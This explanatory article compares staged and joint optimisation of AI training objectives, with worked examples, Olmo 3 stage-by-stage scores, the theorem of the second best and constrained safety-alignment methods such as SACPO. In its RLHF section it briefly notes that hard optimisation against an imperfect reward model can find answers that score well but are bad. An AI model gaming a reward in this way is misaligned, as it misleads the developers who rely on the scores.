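# Optimising AI objectives in separate stages: when it gives a worse result than joint optimisation

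## Training in stages: the background

Developers of AI systems rarely train for everything they want at once. In staged optimisation, they train a model on an objective they can state and measure, such as predicting text or solving mathematics problems, and then train it again for something else, such as following instructions, refusing dangerous requests or fitting on a smaller computer. The earlier objective is an idealised target because it omits some requirement, called a deployment constraint, that the finished system must meet. In joint optimisation, the developer chooses all of the model's parameters at once for the final objective, with every constraint in force.

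Training in stages can make the final system worse than joint optimisation would, because the parameters that best suit the first objective may not be a good starting point for the second. Staging can also do no harm, and it may even give a better result when the joint problem is too hard for any real training run to solve well. Much of the evidence comes from language models.

### Language models and pretraining

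A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

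Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens already written. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore treat the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Training methods differ mainly in where the answers come from and how much weight each one gets.

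Pretraining starts with random parameters and adjusts them to raise the probability of each token in a very large body of text, given the tokens before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token counts equally, whatever its quality. The method is easy to scale because it needs no human labels, but the resulting "base model" cannot distinguish preferred outputs from others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a base model as continuing a text rather than answering it.

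### The methods of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on prompts paired with good answers written by people or stronger models. It minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over these pairs, so it is still next-token prediction, but on better-chosen text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to behaviour cloning, the imitation of an expert's recorded actions, and note that it has the same weakness. The demonstrations cover only situations the expert encountered, so a small mistake can put the model in an unfamiliar one, where errors compound.

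For many requests there is no single right answer to imitate, though people can still say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model turns such comparisons into a numerical score $r(x, y)$. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI work behind the InstructGPT models, asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. They then trained the reward model to minimise, over all pairs,

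$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a probability. The difference between two scores is then an estimate of the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Such a reward model is only an approximation, and hard optimisation against it can turn up answers that score well and are bad. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty. In the general form that Wang and colleagues give, the training run maximises

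$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term is the average, over the model's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. It measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which RL started. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models, and applies the penalty at each token. The penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model during RL, so the earlier stage constrains the later one as well as giving it a starting point. If the SFT model almost never gives an answer, making that answer likely during RL incurs a large penalty, even if its reward is high.

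Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. The best policy for the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this reward into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself, and training on it requires only a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. This saves memory, since the usual RLHF set-up keeps four models in memory at once, by Wang and colleagues' count.

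When a program can check the answer, the developer does not need preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model a reward when its final answer matches the known one or its code passes the tests. Wang and colleagues regard this as a stronger signal than human judgement. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), however, RLVR has largely been confined to formal tasks and has generalised poorly to open-ended ones.

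SFT, and DPO in its common form, train on text from outside the model, while RL trains on the model's own output. Zhao and colleagues build their survey around this difference. Outside text can demonstrate behaviour that the model does not yet produce reliably. Training on its own output exposes the model to the situations it gets into and the mistakes it makes.

### One model through its pipeline

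Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, intermediate models and scores for every training stage of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's largest reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, has 32 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Its base training had three parts, all of them next-token prediction, an objective that does not concern truth or helpfulness. The team pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then ran two "midtraining" runs of 100 billion tokens each, rich in mathematics, code and instructions, and averaged the two resulting models. Training on a further 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model could handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Even within base training, one part worked against another. The composite mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during the extension to long texts, although two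 thirds of the data for the extension were short texts, included to limit such damage. The team did plan base training with post-training in mind. They deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in midtraining, and judged candidate data mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training.

The next stage was SFT on about 2.25 million prompts, with reasoning mostly written by other models. SFT trains the model to imitate that reasoning, and its loss doesn't measure whether the model's own reasoning reaches the right answer. For DPO, the team used 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and a rejected answer from a Qwen 3 model about a fiftieth of that size. DPO optimises the contrast within each pair, not the absolute quality of either answer. Further SFT on the larger Qwen model's reasoning made Olmo worse, but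 training on the contrast with the smaller model's answers made it better.

RL came last, on about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. The mathematics checker gives 1 if the final answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise, so the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone could follow the reasoning. Code has to pass tests, and another language model grades the chat answers. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and report that training stayed stable without it. They still limited the size of each update, but no term in the objective kept the model close to what it had learned from SFT and DPO. After the first release, they continued the same run for another 21 days, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think.

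| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

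Mathematics scores improved at every step. The chat score gained 9.5 points in DPO and then lost all of them in RL. Both changes were far larger than the run-to-run variation the team measured on that benchmark, which was roughly 1.2 points. Factual recall ended lower than it was after SFT. Safety scores rose sharply during longer RL, although safety was not one of the four domains in the RL data. Nobody has trained an Olmo jointly on all these objectives, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the chat and mathematics gains were compatible.

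Stages can also help one another. Ettinger and colleagues found that RL brought larger improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a Meta model in *Muse Glimmer 30B*. They added a distillation stage between SFT and RL, training the model to match the output probabilities of a larger one, and this consistently improved the results of RL.

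The order of stages varies between developers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes SFT, then RLVR, then RL on software engineering, then RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages, also ending with RLHF, which shapes open-ended quality that no program can check. Other developers train specialist models in parallel and distil them into one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with twelve specialists, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) with two, one for agentic tasks (long tasks that involve using tools) and one for alignment. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that some developers skip RL and rely on distilled SFT data alone, or merge the parameters of finished models. Jiang and colleagues find that developers still usually run SFT and RL one after the other, though work that mixes the two is growing quickly.

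### Three cases

What result would the developer have got by optimising for the final objective from the start, and could a real training run have found it? The form of these questions depends on the constraint.

A developer may need a model to solve mathematics problems in a way that a person, or a weaker model, can verify. The developer can first train the model with a checker like Olmo's, which looks at only the final answer, and then teach it to write checkable solutions. Alternatively, the developer can reward correctness and checkability together from the beginning. The two approaches may produce different results if, during the first stage of staged training, the model comes to rely on methods that are hard to write down in a checkable form.

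Meta trained Muse Glimmer first and then compressed it to fit graphics cards with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits each, the model's weights take up 55.7 gigabytes. The team rounded most of them to between four and six bits, which brought the language model under 20 gigabytes. Average accuracy over 15 benchmarks fell from 75.7% to 75.6% in the version for larger cards and to 74.8% in the version for smaller ones. These drops are small, but they are measured against the original model, not against a model of the same size in gigabytes trained at low precision throughout.

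The stakes are highest for safety. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human preferences, it performed worse on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation, an effect they called an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL run reversed much of the decline without lowering the labellers' preference for the model, which is a step from staged towards joint optimisation. The project also used different priorities for training and evaluation. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The Muse Glimmer team introduced safety earlier, by including safety examples in the SFT data and penalising policy violations during RL.

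### Why developers train in stages

Each stage needs its own kind of data, and the amounts differ greatly. Olmo's pretraining text contains trillions of tokens, whereas its RL set has about 105,000 prompts, each with a way to score the answer. Some of the data can be collected only after an earlier stage is finished. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons from the outputs of their SFT model, and many of their prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions. They add that one can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest model, training a new reward model and running RL again.

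Cost is another reason to train in stages. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, and base training accounted for 47 of those days. A developer who retrained from the beginning after every change to the safety data would pay the full cost each time. With stages, the team could build several models on one base, including one that answers without written reasoning. RL is also expensive, because the model must write long answers before they can be scored. During Olmo's RL stage, 20 machines generated answers for every 8 that updated the parameters, and those 8 still spent three quarters of their time waiting.

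A more basic obstacle to doing everything at once is that RL of the kind used for Olmo learns from differences in reward between several answers to one prompt, so it learns nothing if all the answers fail. A network with random parameters would fail practically every mathematics problem, so some earlier stage has to bring it to the point where it sometimes succeeds. *Rufus-Air* describes SFT in this role, reporting from experience that it sets the level from which RL improves. Pretraining is much harder to omit than SFT, which is not strictly necessary for this purpose. Wang and colleagues recount that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 obtained long chains of reasoning by applying RL directly to a base model.

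Training in stages also lets people divide the work. Separate groups, even at different companies, can train specialists like Solar's at the same time. *What Broke & Why* assumes that its readers begin with a model that already follows instructions. These readers cannot use joint optimisation, because the earlier stages are finished and they lack the data and budget to repeat them.

Finally, part of the objective may be unknown when training begins. Meta released Muse Glimmer's weights for others to adapt, and cannot list in advance the uses they will find. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem when they asked labellers to mark outputs as potentially harmful. They stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs, and instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

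## What counts as a loss from staging

When a model trained in stages scores poorly on the final objective, staging may not be the cause. Perhaps no model could meet the deployment constraint and score much higher. Even if a better model exists, joint training might in practice have produced one that scores lower than the staged model.

### Definitions

Let $x$ stand for everything the developer can choose, chiefly the model's parameters. Let $F_0(x)$ be the score of $x$ on the idealised target, and $F(x)$ its score on the final objective with the deployment constraint in force. If $x$ breaks the constraint, $F(x)$ is minus infinity. Both scores use the same scale, and higher is better. Staged optimisation ends at some $x_S$, and a real joint training run ends at some $x_J$. Then

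$$\text{price of the constraint} = \max_x F_0(x) - \max_x F(x)$$

$$\text{staging loss} = \max_x F(x) - F(x_S)$$

$$\text{search gap} = \max_x F(x) - F(x_J)$$

No training method can recover the loss caused by the constraint, because even perfect joint optimisation incurs it. The staging loss is never negative, because an exact joint optimiser chooses among all possible $x$, including $x_S$, so its result is at least as good. This assumes that both procedures have the same options, such as the same model size, and it applies only to $F$. A staged model may well do better on $F_0$, because one stage optimised $F_0$ alone.

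A real joint run has no such guarantee. Subtracting one definition from another gives

$$F(x_S) - F(x_J) = \text{search gap} - \text{staging loss}$$

so the staged model wins whenever the search gap is the larger of the two. Suppose the best attainable score is 80, the staged model reaches 74 and the joint run reaches 71. The staging loss is 6 and the search gap is 9, yet anyone comparing the two models sees only that staging won by 3 points. If the joint run had reached 77, the comparison would have shown a staging loss of at least 3. Nobody knows the best attainable score for a large language model, so experiments can usually establish only a lower bound of this kind.

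Joint problems are often harder to solve. *Relationship between coupling and the controllability Grammian in co-design problems* (Peters, Papalambros and Ulsoy, 2015) says that, for products combining a physical device with a controller, optimising both at once is more difficult and more computationally intensive than optimising one after the other. It adds that engineers could not fully determine how strongly the two problems interact until they had solved them, so they had to choose a procedure before knowing how much worse the staged result would be.

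*V2VCrafter* (2026), which concerns generating consistent street-view images across vehicles, gives a proof that staging makes the search easier. Joint training mixes the gradients, or directions of parameter change, from two parts of the task, and adds a coupling term to the paper's measure of optimisation difficulty. Training in two stages, with the first stage's parameters fixed during the second, removes this term, but fixing those parameters also makes a loss from staging possible. The proof relies on assumptions about the training process and concerns how hard the search is rather than how good the best solution is.

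### A worked example

Suppose a developer chooses two numbers, $u$ and $v$, to minimise the cost

$$f(u, v) = u^2 + v^2 + 1.8uv$$

In the mathematics case, $u$ might describe how a model writes up a solution and $v$ the method it uses to find one. Without a constraint, the best choice is $u = v = 0$, at a cost of 0. Deployment then forces $u = -1$. If the developer keeps $v = 0$ from the first stage, the cost is 1. But with $u = -1$ the cost equals

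$$1 + v^2 - 1.8v = 0.19 + (v - 0.9)^2$$

so the best $v$ is 0.9 and the lowest possible cost is 0.19. Lower is better here, so the subtractions run the other way. The price of the constraint is $0.19 - 0 = 0.19$, and the staging loss is $1 - 0.19 = 0.81$.

Zero was the right value of $v$ for the first stage's problem. It became wrong only when $u$ moved, because the cross term $1.8uv$ makes the best $v$ depend on $u$. Without that term, both routes give a total loss of 1 and the staging loss is zero. If the coefficient is $c$ instead of 1.8, with $c$ between $-2$ and 2, the staging loss is $c^2/4$, and the loss that the constraint causes even under joint optimisation is $1 - c^2/4$. A weak interaction of $c = 0.2$ gives a staging loss of only 0.01. A stronger interaction reduces the loss from the constraint, because adjusting $v$ can offset more of the damage, but a developer who leaves $v$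 unchanged gets none of that reduction.

The loss disappears if the second stage can choose $v$ freely, and shrinks if it can move $v$ only part of the way. At $v = 0.45$, halfway to the best value, the remaining loss is about 0.20. A penalty for moving away from the first stage's result can keep $v$ from reaching its best value. If the second stage minimises $f + \beta v^2$, it ends at $v = 0.9/(1 + \beta)$, which is halfway when $\beta = 1$. The KL penalty in RLHF can have a similar effect, although it acts on the model's output probabilities and not directly on its parameters.

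If each stage solves its own problem exactly, staging causes a loss only when the choices interact and the later stage does not fully revise the earlier choice. Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, reach the same conclusion about particle detectors, where physicists traditionally settle the hardware before tuning the software that analyses its data. They minimise $A(h) + B(s) + h^\top M s$, where $h$ and $s$ are lists of hardware and software settings and the matrix $M$ holds the cross terms. When those terms are strong, they say, one pass through the stages typically gives a suboptimal design because nobody revisits the early decisions.

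The interaction can also come from a shared budget, even if hardware and software contribute separately to performance and the objective has no cross term. In machine learning, for example, processing more examples at once leaves less of a graphics card's memory for other uses. A first stage that uses up a shared budget limits what the second can do.

Dorigo and colleagues compare problems by dividing the result of joint optimisation by the average result of staged optimisation over different starting points. When the objective is to be minimised, a ratio well below 1 indicates a large loss from staging. In the quadratic example, the ratio is 0.19 when starting from $v = 0$.

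### Choosing between whole designs

Some choices, such as one between two designs, cannot be adjusted gradually. Suppose design A scores 10 on the idealised target but 4 once the constraint applies, while design B scores 9 without the constraint and 8 with it. If the first stage uses only the ideal score, it selects A, and the final score is 4. Joint optimisation selects B and scores 8. The loss from the constraint is $10 - 8 = 2$, and the loss from staging is $8 - 4 = 4$. The design and the constraint interact, because the constraint lowers A's score by six points but B's by only one. If it lowered both scores equally, A would stay ahead and staging would cause no loss.

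The developer could avoid this loss by applying the constraint to both designs before choosing. Engineers use a version of this called a nested strategy, in which they find the best controller for each candidate device and then compare the complete systems. *On the coupling between the plant and controller optimization problems* (Fathy, Reyer and colleagues, 2001) shows that nested and simultaneous strategies guarantee the best overall system, but sequential strategies and iterative ones, which alternate between optimising the device and the controller, do not.

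Going back and forth between stages can fail when two changes would improve the result together but each makes it worse alone. *StoBasket* (Heng, 2026) gives an example in which a shop can suggest two changes to a customer's basket of burger ingredients. Half of customers accept an upgrade to the burger patties, and each acceptance costs the shop \$2 in margin, so this offer loses \$1 per customer on average. Cheddar has a margin of \$10, but only 2% of customers buy it when the shop offers it alone, so the offer brings in \$0.20 on average and loses \$0.30 after a display cost of \$0.50. However, 80% of customers who accept the upgrade buy the cheddar, and the two offers together earn an average of \$2.60. A shop that starts with no offers and considers one change at a time will never make either offer, however often it reconsiders.

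Heng proves that when offers interact, staged selection cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. The burger figures are deliberately extreme, though. In simulations based on real Instacart grocery baskets, the gain from choosing upgrades and additions jointly rather than independently was 10.2% of the attainable margin.

### The theorem of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the general argument in 1956. They showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for perfect efficiency, meeting all the others is generally not the best policy.

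Their proof concerns the maximisation of a function $W(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ subject to a limit $G(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$. In economics, $W$ is social welfare, the $x_i$ are quantities of goods, and $G$ describes what the economy can produce. Writing $W_i$ and $G_i$ for the derivatives with respect to $x_i$, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{W_i}{W_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n}$$

for every good $i$. The rate at which good $i$ can replace good $n$ without changing welfare must equal the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now suppose that something prevents this for good 1 and forces $W_1/W_n = k\,G_1/G_n$, with $k$ different from 1. Maximising again, with this extra constraint, gives a new condition for each of the other goods:

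$$\frac{W_i}{W_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n} \cdot \frac{1 + \mu H_i / (\beta G_i)}{1 + \mu H_n / (\beta G_n)}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\mu$ measure how tightly the original limit and the new constraint bind, and $H_i$ measures how much a change in $x_i$ shifts the relation that the new constraint fixes. The old rule for good $i$ remains correct only if the last fraction equals 1. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) reports that later economists traced this exception to restrictive conditions under which $W$ and $G$ separate into independent parts.

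Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, illustrates the result with a small country that produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. Ideally it would charge no import duties. Suppose it has a duty on Z that it cannot change. The best duty on Y is then generally not zero, even though a zero duty would bring the country closer to the ideal. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best duty on Y is positive but lower than the duty on Z. If people tend to consume Y together with X, the best duty on Y is higher than the one on Z. If they tend to consume Y together with Z, the country should subsidise Y. Like $v = 0$ in the quadratic example, a zero duty on Y was right only while the other value was also at its ideal.

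The theorem is stronger than the quadratic example requires. In that example, the constraint changes the best value of $v$ but not the rule for choosing it, which is that no small change in $v$ should lower the cost. In Lipsey and Lancaster's problem, the constraint applies to a relation between marginal values, so the rule itself changes. Wiens stresses that only some constraints change the rule.

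The theorem also assumes that quantities vary continuously, so it does not strictly cover designs A and B, although the same reasoning applies informally. Wiens uses an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which a buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls. If the dealer has none, the buyer may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford matches the ideal in two respects and the Mercedes in none.

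Wiens argues that the theorem is about optimisation in general, and mentions the performance of algorithms as one possible application. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. If the cross term is small, keeping the ideal value of $v$ is only slightly wrong and may be good enough.

Keeping the ideal value may be the best choice when the constraint is unknown. Lipsey discusses the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that policymakers who do not know which way to depart from the ideal rule should follow it, because a step in the wrong direction would do more harm than a step in the right direction would do good. In the quadratic example, if deployment is equally likely to force $u = 1$ or $u = -1$, the expected cost is $1 + v^2$, so the ideal value $v = 0$ is the best choice in advance. The staging loss is still 0.81 once the constraint is known, but only a later revision of $v$ could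 have avoided it. Lipsey objects that Ng's argument holds only if harm grows ever faster with distance from the ideal, and in his own tariff model it does not when duties are high. For developers like Meta, who release a model before knowing its uses, Ng's argument gives some support for training for the ideal first, provided that later users can change enough of the model.

### Forgetting, proxy error and curricula

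Later stages of training often undo some of what earlier ones taught. This forgetting can cause a staging loss, but a loss can also occur without it. In the quadratic example, the loss arises because the second stage leaves $v$ exactly where the first stage put it. Not every decline counts as a loss from staging. Joint optimisation lowers the ideal score by a point when it picks B over A, and that trade is worthwhile. Olmo's lower factual recall after RL might be a similar case, since a jointly trained model might have lost as much recall in exchange for better mathematics.

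Joint optimisation can remove a staging loss but not a proxy error, which is a fault in the final objective itself. Suppose B's score of 8 comes from a reward model, but B is really worth 3 to the developer, while A's score of 4 is accurate. Joint optimisation still picks B, and the staging loss measured on $F$ is still 4, but the developer would be better off with A, the staged result.

Staging loss also arises when the objective of an earlier stage is a poor stand-in for the final one. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one model's output is another's input, such as a depth estimator that supplies a pedestrian detector. They found that improving the first model can make the second one worse, even after the developer retrains the second. One cause is "loss mismatch", where the first model's test penalises errors that do not matter to the second,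 or does not penalise errors that do. Another is that the first model may discard information the second needs. For example, a model that learns to separate cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs alike, which removes much of the information a second model needs to tell breeds apart.

In other cases the information is still there but the second model cannot use it. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the second model can separate two classes only with a straight line, so it does worse when a more accurate first model arranges the data along a curve. In another, the second model could represent the right boundary but has only six training examples from which to learn it. So a second stage that is free to adapt may still adapt badly. Wu and colleagues measure all these errors against the best conceivable second model, so some of the error would remain under joint training.

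A curriculum also has stages, such as easy problems followed by hard ones, but they all serve one final objective. The easy problems help the search, and the last stage trains the whole model for the final objective under all its constraints. A curriculum is therefore a way to narrow the search gap in joint optimisation. SFT works partly as a curriculum when it gives RL some successful answers to learn from, but it can also leave a staging loss if RL cannot fully revise the habits the model picked up during SFT.

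## Conditions under which separate stages lose nothing

In the quadratic example, staging causes no loss if the second stage can freely revise the first stage's result. Training with a KL penalty can also avoid a loss, because the starting policy already contains everything about the first stage's objective that the second stage needs.

### The result for KL-penalised training

Suppose a developer wants answers with a high helpfulness reward $r$ and requires an average safety score $g$ of at least $b$. The joint problem is

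$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \ge b$$

For a single prompt, writing out the KL term turns the quantity to be maximised into

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives a distribution, $\pi_r(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$, and the objective becomes

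$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy without a safety requirement, and a perfect first stage would produce it.

This equation also solves the joint problem, because it holds for every policy, including the safe ones, and $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy. Maximising the left-hand side among safe policies therefore means finding the safe policy with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi_r$. A safety stage finds exactly that policy if it starts from $\pi_r$ and moves as little as possible, measured by this divergence, until the requirement holds. Staging then loses nothing, and the constraint lowers the objective by $\beta$ times the divergence. The argument works for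 any set of permitted policies.

When the requirement concerns an average score, the solution has a simple form. Give safety a weight $\lambda$ and maximise the average of $r + \lambda g$ with the same penalty. Putting $r + \lambda g$ in place of $r$ in the derivation gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) + \lambda g(y))/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_r(y)\, e^{\lambda g(y)/\beta}$$

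The safety stage multiplies each probability by a tilt, $e^{\lambda g/\beta}$, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The right $\lambda$ is the smallest non-negative value that meets the requirement, which is zero if $\pi_r$ already meets it. Wachi, Tran and colleagues prove the result in this form in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, assuming that some policy exceeds the requirement. They extend it to several safety scores, each with its own tilt.

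### A worked example with three answers

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with equal probability, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is 4 for answer one, 2 for answer two and 1 for answer three. Only answer two is safe, so $g$ is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. The developer requires a safe answer with probability at least 8/13. A tilt of 4 on answer two changes the weights to 4, 8 and 1, which just meets this requirement.

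| Policy | Answer one | Answer two | Answer three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After reward training | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| After safety training | 4/13 | 8/13 | 1/13 |

Joint training multiplies the equal starting probabilities by both factors at once, which gives weights of 4, 8 and 1 and so the same final policy as training in stages. Safety training makes both unsafe answers less likely but keeps answer one four times as likely as answer three, the ratio that reward training produced. The best value of the penalised objective falls from $0.85\beta$ to $0.61\beta$, entirely because of the constraint.

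The KL penalty in the safety stage must measure distance from $\pi_r$. If the stage starts from $\pi_r$ but the penalty still refers to the original model, perfect optimisation of safety alone ends at 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. This erases the effect of the helpfulness training, because a perfect optimiser ends at the same place wherever it starts.

Wachi and colleagues point out that the stages can also run in the opposite order, since multiplication gives the same result either way. This holds when the tilts are fixed in advance, but order matters if each stage stops as soon as it passes its own test. For example, if safety training comes first, a tilt of 3.2 from the reference model is enough to make answer two, the safe one, appear the required 8 times in 13 (62%). Reward training then changes the weights to 4, 6.4 and 1, and the share of safe answers falls to 56%.

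A more serious failure occurs if the first stage gives answers two and three zero probability. Tilting only multiplies probabilities, so zero stays zero and the safety stage can never recover answer two. The final policy then breaks the constraint, which makes the staging loss infinite by definition. Language models normally give every answer some tiny probability, but this may help little in practice. If answer two has a probability of one in a million, the required tilt is about 1.6 million instead of 4, and a model learning from its own samples would see the answer only about once in a million attempts.

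Making the first stage sharper does not by itself cause this problem. Halving its penalty squares the first set of factors to 16, 4 and 1, and the same safety tilt of 4 then gives probabilities of 16/33, 16/33 and 1/33. This policy is less safe than the one in the table because the developer has chosen a different trade-off between reward and safety. Joint training with the same weights would produce the same policy.

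### Stepwise alignment

Wachi and colleagues turned the result into a training method, Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO). It first applies DPO to helpfulness comparisons, with the SFT model as the reference and a penalty of $\beta$. It then applies DPO to safety comparisons, with the resulting model as the reference and a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. Either step can use another loss, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. The two datasets need not share any prompts.

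The SACPO experiments used Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a public dataset with more than 30,000 expert judgements. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and harmlessness on 83 dangerous ones. A score of 0.5 means no improvement. The two-stage models below all use $\beta/\lambda = 0.025$.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
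|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| DPO for safety only | 0.605 | 0.811 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.596 | 0.692 |
| DPO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| KTO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 0.725 | 0.789 |
| DPO for helpfulness, then KTO for safety | 0.479 | 0.491 |
| DPO for safety, then DPO for helpfulness | 0.638 | 0.761 |

Safe RLHF is a joint method that trains reward and safety models, then uses RL to adjust the language model and $\lambda$ at the same time. Two rounds of DPO beat it on both measures, which is consistent with the joint run's search gap exceeding the staging loss. But the comparison also changes the learning algorithm, so some or all of the advantage may come from replacing RL with DPO. KTO's failure in the safety stage, which Wachi and colleagues could not fully explain, shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter.

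Reversing the order gave somewhat lower scores, but this is not an exact test of the theory. When safety came first, Wachi and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.1, so the two orders put different weights on helpfulness and safety. The theory predicts equal results only when those weights match.

SACPO still needs a value for $\lambda$, and its developers tried several. They also proposed a variant that needs less computation. It trains one model with a deliberately large $\lambda$ and averages its parameters with those of the helpful model. With three quarters of the weight on the safer model, the averaged model scored 0.764 for helpfulness and 0.768 for harmlessness. An average of two separately trained models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored almost the same for helpfulness (0.759) but only 0.617 for harmlessness. The theorem concerns output probabilities and does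 not cover averages of parameters, so the only evidence for this variant is experimental.

Wachi and colleagues also bound how much reward and safety the method can lose when it uses estimated scores. The bounds grow exponentially with the estimation errors divided by $\beta$, and an error in $\lambda$ enters the same exponent. They assume the true scores are linear functions of known features. They also assume training finds the exact optimum for the estimated scores, so the bounds do not cover errors from DPO training itself.

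### Finding the trade-off before training

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes Constrained Alignment via dualization (CAN), which first finds the right safety weight $\lambda$ without training a language model. CAN then trains the model once, on helpfulness and safety together, with the combined reward $r + \lambda g$.

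Finding $\lambda$ relies on the dual function. For a given $\lambda$, this is the best attainable value of the penalised objective plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which average safety exceeds the requirement. For a single prompt it equals

$$D(\lambda) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r + \lambda (g - b))/\beta}\right]$$

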